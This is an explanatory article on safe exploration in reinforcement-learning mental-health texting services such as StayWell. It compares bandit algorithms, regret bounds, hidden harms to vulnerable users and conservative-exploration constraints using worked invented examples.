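# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with vulnerable mental-health users

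## What does it mean for a mental-health system to explore on its users?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by acting, recording the results and adjusting. Developers of mental-health apps and text-message services use it to decide which tip, exercise or question to send to each person, and when. As part of that learning, the program explores, which means it chooses some actions partly to learn their effects, not only because they currently look best. Safe exploration means doing this without harming users, which is much harder when they are depressed, anxious or suicidal.

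*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) dates the mathematics of bandit problems to the 1930s. Its first purpose was medical. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) recounts that researchers wanted "ethical" trials that would yield useful data while keeping harm to patients low. Advertisers and online shops later adopted the methods, and *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes their use in mobile health as much more recent. So a fair amount of the practical experience with these algorithms comes from advertising and online shopping, where a bad guess loses a click.

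### Choosing today's message

Suppose a service texts a woman every day to ask her to rate her mood from 1 to 9. Over the past week, her ratings have averaged 3. This morning the service has to choose whether to send her a tip about exercise, coping with distress, or dealing with other people, or to send nothing.

StayWell, a 60-day text-message programme that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley ran in 2021 and 2022, made this choice every day for several hundred people. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. The programme sent six categories of tips drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy and dialectical behaviour therapy, two established talking treatments; "no message" was a seventh option. Each morning the algorithm updated a regression model for each user,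 then picked one of the seven options and one of three time windows. The model's inputs included the day of the week, the user's average mood over the past week, the category and time of the previous message, and the days since each category was last sent. Three hours after each tip, users received a text asking them to rate their mood, and the algorithm was designed to raise these ratings.

Each option is called an action, or an arm. In a clinical trial, "arm" also means one of the groups being compared, and StayWell had adaptive, random and control arms. The context is the information the algorithm takes in before choosing. The reward is the number it tries to raise, here the mood rating. A policy is the rule that maps what the system knows about a user to an action or to probabilities of actions. In StayWell's random trial arm, the policy ignored the user and gave each option a one-in-seven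 chance every day.

A bandit is a learning problem in which each choice brings a reward and the designer assumes that the choice doesn't affect later situations. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm also takes in facts such as the user's mood before it chooses. *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (2019) gives a medical example in which the context is the patient's record, exploration is trying a new drug, and exploitation is staying with the known one.

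Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, describe full reinforcement learning as also accounting for how an action affects the user's future states, and so how well later actions will work. If an exercise tip makes a depressed user feel like a failure and she ignores the next four messages, a simple bandit records a low rating for the tip but doesn't count the ignored messages against it. Gonzalez and colleagues call contextual bandits "myopic" for this reason. StayWell looks closest to a contextual bandit, although its context includes a record of recent messages, which would let it pick up some effects of repetition.

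The reward is usually a proxy for a more important outcome that nobody can measure quickly. In a salt-reduction trial, Gonzalez and colleagues rewarded their algorithm when a user opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a shop or restaurant, because no sensor could detect whether the person then chose the low-salt option. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, asks separately whether raising a short-term proxy like this improves lasting health.

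Theorists score a learner by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. In the form that *Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits* (2024) gives,

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu_{a^*}-\mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of decisions, $\mu_a$ is the average reward of action $a$, $a^*$ is the best action and $a_t$ is the one the system took at decision $t$. With context, the best action can differ from person to person.

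Regret is a sum, and a sum hides who lost. A simulation shows how much this can matter. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health*, built a texting system with the non-profit Mental Health America, and they simulated it before the main launch. One scenario concerned whether a message should include a rationale, a sentence on why a technique helps. They assumed that for users in a good mood the rationale raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.875, and that for users in a low mood it cuts the reward from 0.25 to 0. (The formula printed in the paper codes mood the other way round; these figures follow its prose.)

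If half the users are in a low mood, including the rationale gives an average reward of about 0.44, and omitting it gives about 0.38. A bandit that ignores mood would therefore tend to settle on including it. Always including the rationale is the better policy by the usual measure, with a regret of 12.5 over 100 decisions against 18.75 for never including it, but all of its regret falls on the users in a low mood.

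### What systems explore

In practice, the arms are mostly small variations in what the system sends and when. StayWell varied the type and timing of tips. The Mental Health America system varied whether a message included a rationale or a web link, and which of four interaction styles it used. Its context included up to 12 variables, including mood, energy and a psychological distress score, and its rewards were helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5 and clicks on links.

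Albers and colleagues reuse data from four studies in which the system chose among somewhat more substantial interventions. In one, it chose among challenges built on four coping strategies for mental well-being. In others, on quitting smoking, it chose persuasive strategies or decided whether the user got feedback from a human. To learn whether human feedback helps, the system has to leave some people without it. The risk is modest for smokers preparing to quit but much greater for someone in despair.

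Mathematically, an arm can be any size. It can be a self-help programme that lasts weeks, or a chatbot's conversational strategy, such as challenging a hopeless thought or listening. The larger the arm, the longer a user lives with a poor choice before the system can correct it.

### The cost of never exploring

A system gets feedback only on the action it took. If a cautious designer has it send only what clinicians think best, and that means sixty days of exercise tips for one user, the system collects ratings only after exercise tips. Those ratings don't show whether another message, or no message, would have helped that person more.

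Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, analysed the 373 adults in StayWell's random trial arm. No category of tip raised mood by more than 0.06 points on average on the nine-point scale, and none of these average effects was distinguishable from zero. However, tips on building a sense of competence and tips on handling relationships were associated with better mood when they arrived in the morning and the recipient was in poor or fair health. The analysis tested six categories against several moderating factors, so chance alone could produce one or two such results, and these associations are tentative. Still, a service that sent everyone the same tip at the same hour could not have detected them.

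What a system learns about its users can also become outdated. Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, model messages that lose their effect through repetition and partly regain it after a rest. They add that an algorithm built only to keep regret low can over-adapt to early observations and discard a treatment too soon. Kumar and colleagues simulated a related trade-off. With 100 users and a real difference between two messages, their bandit, which shifts users towards whichever message looks better, detected the difference 72% of the time. Assigning messages at random with equal probability detected it 87% of the time. With 1,000 users, the gap narrowed to 97% against 100%.

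A system that follows habit instead of exploring still favours some techniques over others. In a four-week field study of support for changing health behaviour, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), language models choosing on their own picked one technique, emphasising the benefits of acting, 60–70% of the time, while bandits spread their choices more evenly. Nobody had shown that this technique suited the users best.

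The alternative is to learn from existing records. According to Zhao, most healthcare reinforcement learning does this because unsafe exploration is unacceptable. But records contain the least evidence about treatments that clinicians seldom chose. It is also hard to separate a treatment's effect from the clinician's reasons for choosing it, which the record may leave out.

Non-response, meaning no improvement, is another reason to count a lack of exploration as harmful to users and not only to science. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Taher, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the possible negative effects of treatment, since time in a useless programme can keep someone from a better one. On that view, a service that sends an ineffective message for 60 days is doing a less visible kind of harm. A service therefore can't show that it is safe just by saying that it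 never experiments, though this doesn't justify any particular trial on any particular person.

### Who is vulnerable, and when

Vulnerable users here include people who have current symptoms or suicidal thoughts, are very young or very old, are in acute crisis, or are less able to refuse because they are exhausted, confused or have nowhere else to turn. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, warn that sustained contact with AI companions and health agents can foster dependence and inappropriate influence, especially among minors and vulnerable users. They also want people to keep the ability to choose, refuse and correct, so protecting users shouldn't become managing them.

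Such users are not rare. StayWell recruited nearly three quarters of its participants through social-media adverts. In its random trial arm, the average starting score on a standard depression questionnaire was 10.9, above the range that Arévalo Avalos and colleagues class as minimal to mild (below 10). About three quarters of that group had trouble meeting basic needs.

A user's risk state is their current condition as it relates to danger, such as calm, distressed or suicidal. This state changes over time. *Self-Care and Mental Health* (2026) describes well-being as a continuum between healthy, distressed and recovering, and urges designers not to assume that users' states are static. Suicidal thoughts change quickly. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a systematic review of 23 studies that surveyed people repeatedly in daily life, found that suicidal ideation varies substantially over time. *Proximal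 Risk for Suicide* describes suicidal thinking and behaviour as fluid across hours and days, with crises that are typically brief.

A learning system can miss a sudden danger if the context it uses changes slowly. Suppose a user rates her mood 6 on six days and 1 on the seventh. Her weekly average falls only to 5.3, a drop of well under half a standard deviation, based on the spread of ratings in StayWell's random trial arm. Taher and colleagues found that studies reduced risk mainly by excluding high-risk groups, but screening at enrolment can also miss sudden changes because it assesses a user's risk on only one day.

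### Kinds of harm

Taher and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of digital mental-health programmes. They did not single out systems that learn, so their figures indicate what such programmes can do to people and not how often exploration does it. Together with the burden that Zhao describes, the main kinds of harm are these:

- Mood or symptoms get worse. Reported deterioration rates are around 12%, similar to face-to-face therapy, and some of those people would have got worse anyway.
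- The content itself causes distress. Users reported revived traumatic memories, lost sleep, and rumination set off by frequent questions about how they were.
- The system misses a crisis and sends a routine tip to someone who needs a person.
- Messages become a burden, or wear out their welcome and their effect.
- The user drops out of care, or comes to depend on the programme. In one study 8.1% felt dependent on it when treatment ended, though none still did at follow-up.
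- The user self-harms or attempts suicide.

One trial in the review gave an online self-help programme to people with suicidal thoughts and compared them with a waiting-list group. Of 402 participants, 44 attempted suicide during the study, 22 in each group, and two died by suicide, one in each group. The even split gives no sign that the programme caused attempts. In a population like this, such events happen under every option, so a single one is weak evidence about the effect of the message that came before it.

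### Why this is not like recommending films

Film services constantly explore on their customers, and hardly anyone minds, because a bad film only wastes an evening and the next suggestion can make up for it. Regret builds in the same assumption because it is summed over decisions, so a thousand slightly better messages can offset one disastrous one. But no later message can make up for a user's death. Most tips are nowhere near this dangerous (one of StayWell's suggests breathing in for three seconds and out for three). Zhao sensibly proposes requiring more evidence for an action the more immediate and irreversible it is.

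A bad trial also burdens one identifiable person, while the benefit may go to others. How much of it goes to others depends on the design. StayWell fitted a separate model to each user, so a woman who received a useless tip on day 10 could at least hope for better ones by day 20. A bandit that pools data across users applies much of what it learns from her to people who enrol after she has left.

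The harm often does not appear in the data. One StayWell participant replied to an automated message about improving mood, writing that they might as well die. A keyword alert flagged the reply, and the lead researcher wrote to check that the person was safe. But the algorithm's reward was a number from 1 to 9, and Arévalo Avalos and colleagues do not list free text among its inputs. Another 54 people left by texting "Stop", after 17 days on average, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. In Taher and colleagues' review, 8 of 23 studies collected no safety data.

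A system that learns from mood ratings can miss harm when users who feel worse stop replying. Suppose ten people receive a new message. Eight feel slightly better and rate their mood 7, while two feel much worse and stop replying. If the system skips missing ratings, it records an average of 7 and sends the message more often.

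## What do optimism bonuses and Thompson sampling do when an untested action is harmful?

Even if every user rated messages promptly and honestly, the system would still have to send an untested message to someone to learn its effect. How many people receive the message before the system drops it depends on the exploration rule. Designers mostly choose among epsilon-greedy, upper confidence bound (UCB) methods and Thompson sampling.

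An invented example shows how optimism bonuses and Thompson sampling differ. A service for distressed people has a standard message that its clinicians know helps 60% of them. It adds a new message that looks promising but actually helps only 40%. Each of 1,000 users gets one of the two messages and reports whether it helped (reward 1) or not (reward 0). For every five people who get the new message instead of the standard one, the service helps one fewer person on average. The figures for this example are calculated for a typical run, not taken from a study, and individual runs can differ widely by chance.

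### Epsilon-greedy

For most users, epsilon-greedy picks the message with the best average so far. For a small share of users, ε, it picks at random from all the messages. With ε at 0.1 and two messages, one user in twenty gets the new message through these random picks, or about 50 of the first 1,000. Early luck adds a few more, because if the first two recipients improve, the new message's average is 100%, and the rule sends it to nearly everyone until failures pull that average below 60%.

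The share of users given a random message never shrinks. By the time 100,000 people have used the service, about 5,000 have received a message that the first hundred or so trials had already clearly shown to be inferior. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that a constant ε makes regret grow in proportion to the number of users. They fix this by letting ε fall as 1/n, where n is the number of users so far.

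The proof for this repair requires the designer to supply a number no larger than the true gap between the best action and the runner-up, which nobody knows before testing. Even with the correct gap of 0.2, and with the other constant set to 5, roughly where the guarantee begins to hold, the schedule assigns the first 250 users entirely at random and gives the new message to about 300 of the first 1,000. It takes about 12,000 users before the schedule has exposed fewer people in total than a fixed ε of 0.1.

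In Auer and colleagues' simulations, a well-tuned ε-greedy rule with a shrinking ε almost always did best, but they tuned it using the true gap in average reward between the best and second-best options, and its performance fell quickly when it was poorly tuned. The rule also did badly on some menus with several inferior options, because its random trials choose among all options equally often. With seven messages and ε fixed at 0.1, random exploration selects each message about once in every 70 trials, whether the message is dangerous or merely dull.

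### UCB1

UCB methods replace the random trials with a calculation. UCB1, from the same 2002 paper, first tries each action once. After that it gives every action an index,

$$\text{index}_a(t)=\bar{x}_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ is the action's average reward so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the system has tried it and $t$ is the number of users so far. The action with the highest index goes to the next user. The square root is the optimism bonus. It is large for an action with few trials and shrinks as trials accumulate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as an "optimistic, yet statistically plausible" view of each action's average reward.

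If the designers treat the standard message's 60% success rate as settled, it carries no bonus. After the new message has gone to 100 users and helped 40 of them, its index is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, still above 0.60. The evidence against it is already strong, since a message that really helped 60% of people would do this badly in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. UCB1 keeps sending it because the bonus is based on a much stricter standard of proof. In Auer and colleagues' derivation, the chance that an action's true average lies above its index, for a given number of trials of that action, is at most $t^{-4}$ after $t$ users, which is one in a hundred million after 100 users. If the results track the true 40%, the new message goes to roughly the first 280 users in a row.

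After that, UCB1 returns to the new message only when its bonus again exceeds the gap of 0.2. The count therefore stays near the point where the two are equal:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}=0.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{2\ln t}{0.04}$$

At the thousandth user this gives about 345.

If the standard message also gets a bonus, the new message goes to about 130 of the 1,000 users, according to a formula that *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (Khamaru and Zhang, 2024) derives for how often UCB picks each action. This figure is approximate because the formula is exact only in the limit. The new message is picked less often because the bonus raises the standard message's index from 0.60 to about 0.73. Entering the standard's success rate as a fixed value therefore more than doubles the number of people who get the worse message, even though it sounds cautious. The two versions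 converge only over much longer runs. The long-run regret that *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* (2022) gives for UCB1 implies $2\ln t/0.04$ uses of the new message when both messages carry a bonus, the same as when only the new message does.

The size of the bonus also affects the number of trials. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses $\sqrt{3\ln t/2n}$, which would reduce the 345 trials to about 260. UCB1-TUNED, a variant that adjusts the bonus to how much the rewards vary, would reduce them to about 43. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of Auer and colleagues' experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. They did prove one for UCB1, but it gives little reassurance here because it allows an inferior action $8\ln t/0.04$ trials plus a small constant. That comes to nearly 1,390 trials, more than the service's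 1,000 users.

### Thompson sampling

The third rule, Thompson sampling, is much older. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, saw "no objection to the use of data, however meagre", as a guide when action cannot wait for more. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each action's average reward. For each user, it draws one value from every distribution, picks the action with the highest draw, and updates that action's distribution with the result. The chance of choosing an action therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that the action is the best.

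Before any data arrive, a designer might give the new message a uniform prior (Beta(1,1)), which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the standard message's success rate is again known to be 60%, Thompson sampling gives the first user the new message when the rate it draws from this prior is above 60%, which has probability 0.40. That probability falls to about 0.10 after 4 successes in 10 trials and about 0.002 after 20 in 50. If the observed results match the new message's true success rate of 40%, roughly 35 of the first 1,000 users get it, about a tenth as many as under UCB1.

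About 6% of the time, however, the first three recipients of the worse message all improve by chance, and the next user then gets that message with probability 0.87.

Gonzalez and colleagues say Thompson sampling is the most common approach in digital intervention trials because it assigns options randomly, which lets researchers estimate effects afterwards. In their salt-reduction trial, the algorithm recalculated each participant's probabilities only two and four months after recruitment. Infrequent updates require less computation, but they also mean the algorithm assigns options for longer before it learns from the results. If the invented service recalculated only after every 250 users, about 100 of the first 250 would get the new message.

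Other designs never let the probability of sending a message fall to zero. In *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017) developed a form of Thompson sampling for mobile health and tested it on data from HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. They kept the probability of sending a message between a preset minimum and maximum, reasoning that people lose interest if they get too few messages, feel overwhelmed if they get too many, and change their routines. A user who would do best with no messages still gets them at the minimum rate. These messages don't count towards regret, because Greenewald and colleagues compare the algorithm with the best policy that obeys the same limits. That seems reasonable for walking prompts, but with a minimum like this, the algorithm would never stop testing messages on someone in crisis.

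| Rule, in the invented example | Users of the first 1,000 who get the new message | Fewer people helped |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε fixed at 0.1 | about 50, plus a few through early luck | 10 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε shrinking | about 300 | 60 |
| UCB1, standard fixed at 60% | about 345 | 69 |
| UCB1, both messages with a bonus | about 130 | 26 |
| Thompson sampling, update after every user | about 35 | 7 |
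| Thompson sampling, update after every 250 users | about 100 | 20 |

### The least a good learner can pay

Better algorithms can reduce these numbers only so far. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, in the long run, any learner that performs well on all problems of this kind must try an inferior action at least about

$$\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}(p,q)}$$

times among $T$ users. For yes-or-no rewards, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give a definition of the denominator that amounts to

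$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=p\,\bigl(\ln p-\ln q\bigr)+(1-p)\,\bigl(\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\bigr)$$

where $p$ is the inferior action's success rate and $q$ is the best action's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly data from one source stop looking like data from the other. KL(0.4, 0.6) is about 0.081 and ln 1,000 is about 6.9, so the minimum is roughly 85 users.

Some regret is unavoidable because the learner must do well "on all problems of this kind". A service that always sends the standard message has no regret in the invented example. But if the new message helped 80% of people, the same service would lose reward on every user, and it can't distinguish the two cases until someone tries the message. To do well in both, a learner has to gather enough data on the new message to be confident that it doesn't beat 60%. The chance that a 60% message produces results typical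 of a 40% one shrinks roughly as $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}}$ over $n$ trials, and after 85 trials it is about one in 1,000.

Thompson sampling's 35 users are fewer than the Lai–Robbins bound of 85. This is possible because the bound holds only as the number of users grows without limit, so 85 is only a rough guide for a service of this size. Garivier and colleagues show that regret at first grows almost linearly, and that some algorithms stay well below the Lai–Robbins figure for as long as any experiment could run.

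Learning can be divided into three phases. At first the learner picks all the actions about equally often, then differences between the actions begin to show, and finally further trials only confirm the ranking. A learner may not reach the last phase in practice, especially with many actions. StayWell probably never got close to it, since each user's separate model had only 60 decisions to spread over seven options.

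By the same formula, a learner detects large harms faster than small ones. It would need about 13 trials if the new message helped only 10% of users, but about 1,340 if the message helped 55%, which is more people than the service has. So a learner drops a very bad message early but may keep sending a slightly worse one indefinitely. This is a problem because the worst harms don't always show up in the average.

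### Rare, severe harm

In a second version of the invented example, the new message helps 65% of users but sets off a crisis in one user in 200. The reward is still 1 or 0, so by this measure the new message is better. UCB1, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε would all eventually send it to nearly everyone. The regret would be close to zero, even though five out of every 1,000 recipients would have a crisis. There is about a 65% chance that none of the first 85 recipients would have a crisis, and the service would need about 600 recipients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

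Scoring a crisis as a large loss, say −20, corrects the ranking by lowering the new message's true average to 0.55, below the standard message's 0.60. However, the UCB1 bonus assumes rewards between 0 and 1. With rewards from −20 to 1, the bonus has to be 21 times as large to keep its guarantee, and it takes 441 times as many trials to shrink to the same size. A heavier penalty for a crisis therefore makes UCB1 more optimistic about an untested message, which is nearly the opposite of what the designers intended.

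In the robotics paper *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) write that penalties for danger discourage a learner from repeating its mistakes but don't prevent it from making them. A limit on total danger has a related weakness, since safe moments can offset dangerous ones. Their method, tested on a simulated pole-balancing cart and a simulated drone, estimates the worst plausible outcomes and switches to a separate safety policy when those look bad. They could train the safety policy in advance because a simulated drone can crash any number of times. A mental-health service would need an equally faithful simulation of a person in crisis, which is much harder to build.

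### When the average improves and a group gets worse

Frequent harm can also be hard to see in an average if it falls on one group. In the simulation by Kumar and colleagues from the previous section, the rationale has the best average reward even though it cuts the expected reward of low-mood users from 0.25 to 0.

When a learner ignores mood, low-mood users do better while it is still exploring. They average 0.125 while it assigns the two versions evenly. As evidence in favour of the rationale accumulates, more of them receive it and their average falls towards 0. A more efficient exploration rule makes this decline happen sooner.

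Kumar and colleagues largely solved the problem by giving their simulated learner the user's mood as context. The learner sent the rationale to most good-mood users, which raised the average reward in that group 0.14 above that of random assignment, and it more often left the rationale out for low-mood users. Even with only 100 users, practically every run detected that the rationale's effect depended on mood, though the simulation had made that difference very large.

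But context protects people only if the designers recorded the differences that matter. In the Mental Health America system, the mood variable has two values, one for high mood and one for medium and low mood combined. A message that suits people in a medium mood but hurts people in a low one would cause the same failure again.

### Bonuses for novelty

Full reinforcement learning, which takes the user's later states into account, can cause harm in another way, because designers sometimes add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states or gaining information. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, even if exploring reduces its reward.

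Crises are rare, so the system has little data on them, and a novelty bonus rewards the system for reaching such states. A simple bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the system has met a state. In another invented example, a stable low mood has come up 400 times and is worth 0.5, while acute despair has come up 4 times and is worth 0.1. With the bonus, the stable mood scores 0.55 and despair scores 0.60, so an action that tips a user towards despair looks like the better choice.

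Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explain that an agent must enter states it has never visited in order to explore, but needs some prior knowledge of whether those states are safe. Contextual bandits avoid this danger because, as Greenewald and colleagues note, they do not account for how actions affect future contexts. For the same reason, they cannot avoid a crisis that their own messages are causing. StayWell and the Mental Health America system are bandits or close to it, so the risk of being drawn towards crises applies more to future designs than to those two.

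### An agent that tries everything

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that a learner can get from any state back to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as anyone could from their current position in every environment a computer program could describe. They prove that if such an agent can cause its own destruction, it will eventually either do so or lose the ability to do so, which they call incapacitation.

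The proof first shows that an agent that must do well in every computable world has to keep trying everything. Suppose it tries a course of action ten times in a certain kind of situation and then stops for good. In some possible world consistent with everything it has observed, the eleventh attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The agent must do well in that world too, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after every later attempt. If each attempt carries a fixed chance of disaster, disaster is eventually certain. With a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt, the probability of at least one disaster is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000.

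The theorem covers any event, not only the agent's destruction, so it would apply to a user's death. The alternative to that death is that the agent no longer has any recognisable opportunity to cause it, for example because the service has closed.

The theorem doesn't imply that a service like StayWell will eventually kill someone, because all but one of its conditions fit a support service badly. The exception is the assumption that Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, that no course of action in the real world leads to near-maximal rewards forever. This is easy to accept because people's moods fluctuate too much for that. But the agent in the theorem runs forever and has to be ready for any computable world, while a messaging service runs for months and chooses from a short list of messages that people wrote in advance. Cohen and colleagues say that epsilon-greedy and UCB-style rules are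 asymptotically optimal only in a much more restricted set of environments. A weaker version of the theorem does cover a Thompson sampling agent, but that agent samples entire models of the world and acts on each for long stretches, rather than sampling success rates for a few texts.

The reason for the danger does carry over. The agent repeats its trials because it must find the best action without ruling any out beforehand. The argument doesn't apply to a service that drops either requirement. The definition of success is also questionable, because an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal if it does as well as possible inside the trap. By that standard, a service that has driven a user into a deep depression is optimal if it then does the best it can for the user in that state.

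### Assuming the worst

Pessimism under uncertainty reverses UCB1's rule by ranking actions by the bottom of their plausible range. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* defines this lower confidence bound as the average reward minus the same term that its version of UCB1 adds. In the invented example, the new message starts with no data, so its plausible range includes helping nobody. A pessimistic learner therefore sends all 1,000 users the standard message and never sends the new one, which is worse.

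The rule would also exclude the new message if it helped 80% of people. The service would then help 200 fewer people than it could have, and it would never find out, because it would collect no data on a message it never sends. Results from elsewhere could get the message included. With the textbook's formula and 1,000 users, an earlier trial in which the message had an 80% success rate would need about 260 participants to raise the message's lower bound above 60%.

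Giving up on a possibly better action can still be sensible. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can take a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one, which gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the date never coming, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. Trying the risky action once at the start is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.5875 against 0.5 for never trying. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102 in 103, and the agent should expect to lose more reward than it gains by trying again. An agent that compares expected rewards therefore stops trying, accepting a 1-in-103 chance of permanently missing the better action.

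The paper's own proposal is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing the decision to a mentor, who could be a human. In the long run, Mentee provably does at least as well as the mentor, a much more modest guarantee than finding the best treatment. The approach also depends on a mentor whose own choices are safe.

The downside of caution depends on how well existing care works. If the standard message helps 60% of people, staying with it leaves 400 of the 1,000 without help, and some of them might have responded to something else. Clinical knowledge could narrow the plausible range of a new message's effects before anyone receives it. A designer could also allow some testing, but only while overall results stay close to those expected from the standard message.

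## Can a learning system be held to the standard of existing care while it explores?

In conservative exploration, the algorithm checks before every choice whether it may try something new. The designer names a baseline policy, which is the existing way of choosing actions, and the fraction α of its results that the service is willing to lose. The algorithm may try a new action only if its running total would stay above 1 − α of the baseline's total, even if the action turned out as badly as is plausible given the data so far.

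### The constraint

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, write the requirement as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_{a_i}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_{b_i}\qquad\text{for every } t$$

where $r_{a_i}$ is the expected reward of the action that the algorithm took at decision $i$, and $r_{b_i}$ is the expected reward of the action that the baseline policy would have taken. In the invented service from the previous section, the baseline is the standard message, which helps 60% of people. With α = 0.1, the expected number of people helped must be at least 54 after 100 users and 540 after 1,000.

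The idea comes from business. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a fictional company that wants to experiment with its website but can't lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point, because it needs the cash to operate. Kazerouni and colleagues extended the idea to contextual bandits, with personalised advertising as their main example.

The requirement applies at every decision, not only at the end. A learner that only had to catch up by the last user could experiment heavily on the first few hundred. Wu and colleagues simulated a method of that kind, which performed very well on expected regret but violated the requirement in the early rounds.

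The constraint also applies to expected rewards, not actual outcomes. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no algorithm could guarantee actual outcomes, because even the best policy can do badly by chance. In the example, a service that sends the standard message to all its first 100 users still has about a 9% chance of helping fewer than 54 of them.

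### How the algorithm decides

CLUCB, the algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, goes through the same steps at each decision:

1. It works out which values of the unknown reward parameters are still plausible, given the results so far.
2. It proposes the action with the highest reward under the most favourable of those values, as a UCB method does.
3. It adds up its rewards to date, counting past baseline actions at their known value and everything else, including the proposed action, at the lowest plausible total.
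4. If the sum is at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned by now, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the baseline action.

The designer also sets a small error probability, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plausible values include the true ones at every step, and as long as they do, the constraint holds.

Conservative UCB, the version for bandits without context, never sets an action's worst case below 0, and the new message's worst case is exactly 0 before anyone has tried it. Each standard message earns 0.60 where the constraint requires 0.54, so it adds 0.06 to what Wu and colleagues call the budget. A trial of the new message might earn nothing, so it uses up 0.54, nine times what a standard message adds. The service must therefore send the standard message to nine users for each user on whom it tries the new one, so the new message goes to user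 10, then user 20, then user 30.

The ratio loosens once the results raise the worst-case estimate above zero. If the results match the new message's true rate of 40%, this takes about 45 trials, or 450 users. These figures use the simplest confidence interval in *Conservative Bandits*, narrowed to suit yes-or-no outcomes, with δ = 0.05. Like the earlier figures for this example, they describe a typical run. By user 1,000, about 130 people have received the new message, and the service has helped 26 fewer people than it would have with the standard message alone. UCB1, with the standard message's rate fixed at 60%, would have given the new message to about 345 people. Thompson sampling would have given it to about 35 with no constraint, so a formal guarantee doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people get the worse message.

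The constraint is looser than these numbers suggest. A service that knew the new message helps 40% of users could send it to 300 of every 1,000 users indefinitely and still comply. The count stays lower because the algorithm uses pessimistic estimates when it is uncertain.

### What α costs

A smaller α limits the service's possible gains as well as its losses. The table continues the example over the first 1,000 users for two cases, a new message that helps 40% of people and one that helps 80%.

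| α | Standard messages per trial, at first | People helped if the new message works for 40% | People helped if it works for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never try it) | – | 600 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 598 | 603 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 590 | 749 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 574 | 779 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 551 | 792 |

At α = 0.05, the service risks about 10 successes for a possible gain of about 149. Raising α to 0.1 adds 30 to the possible gain and 16 to the possible loss. At 0.01, the service tries the message on at most 14 people, so it learns hardly anything. In a service of this size, not testing at all would be more defensible than using such a small α, which exposes a few people to an untested message with almost no chance that anyone benefits.

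For contextual bandits, leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bound of Kazerouni and colleagues is

$$R_T\;\lesssim\; d\sqrt{T}\;+\;\frac{d^2\,\Delta_h}{\alpha r_l\,(\alpha r_l+\Delta_l)}$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe the user and the action, $r_l$ is the lowest expected reward the baseline earns at any decision, and $\Delta_l$ and $\Delta_h$ are the smallest and largest amounts by which the baseline falls short of the best action. The $d\sqrt{T}$ term is what an ordinary linear UCB method pays. The other term is the price of caution, and it doesn't grow with $T$ because the algorithm falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times. If the baseline is sometimes as good as the best action, so that $\Delta_l$ is 0, halving α multiplies this price by four.

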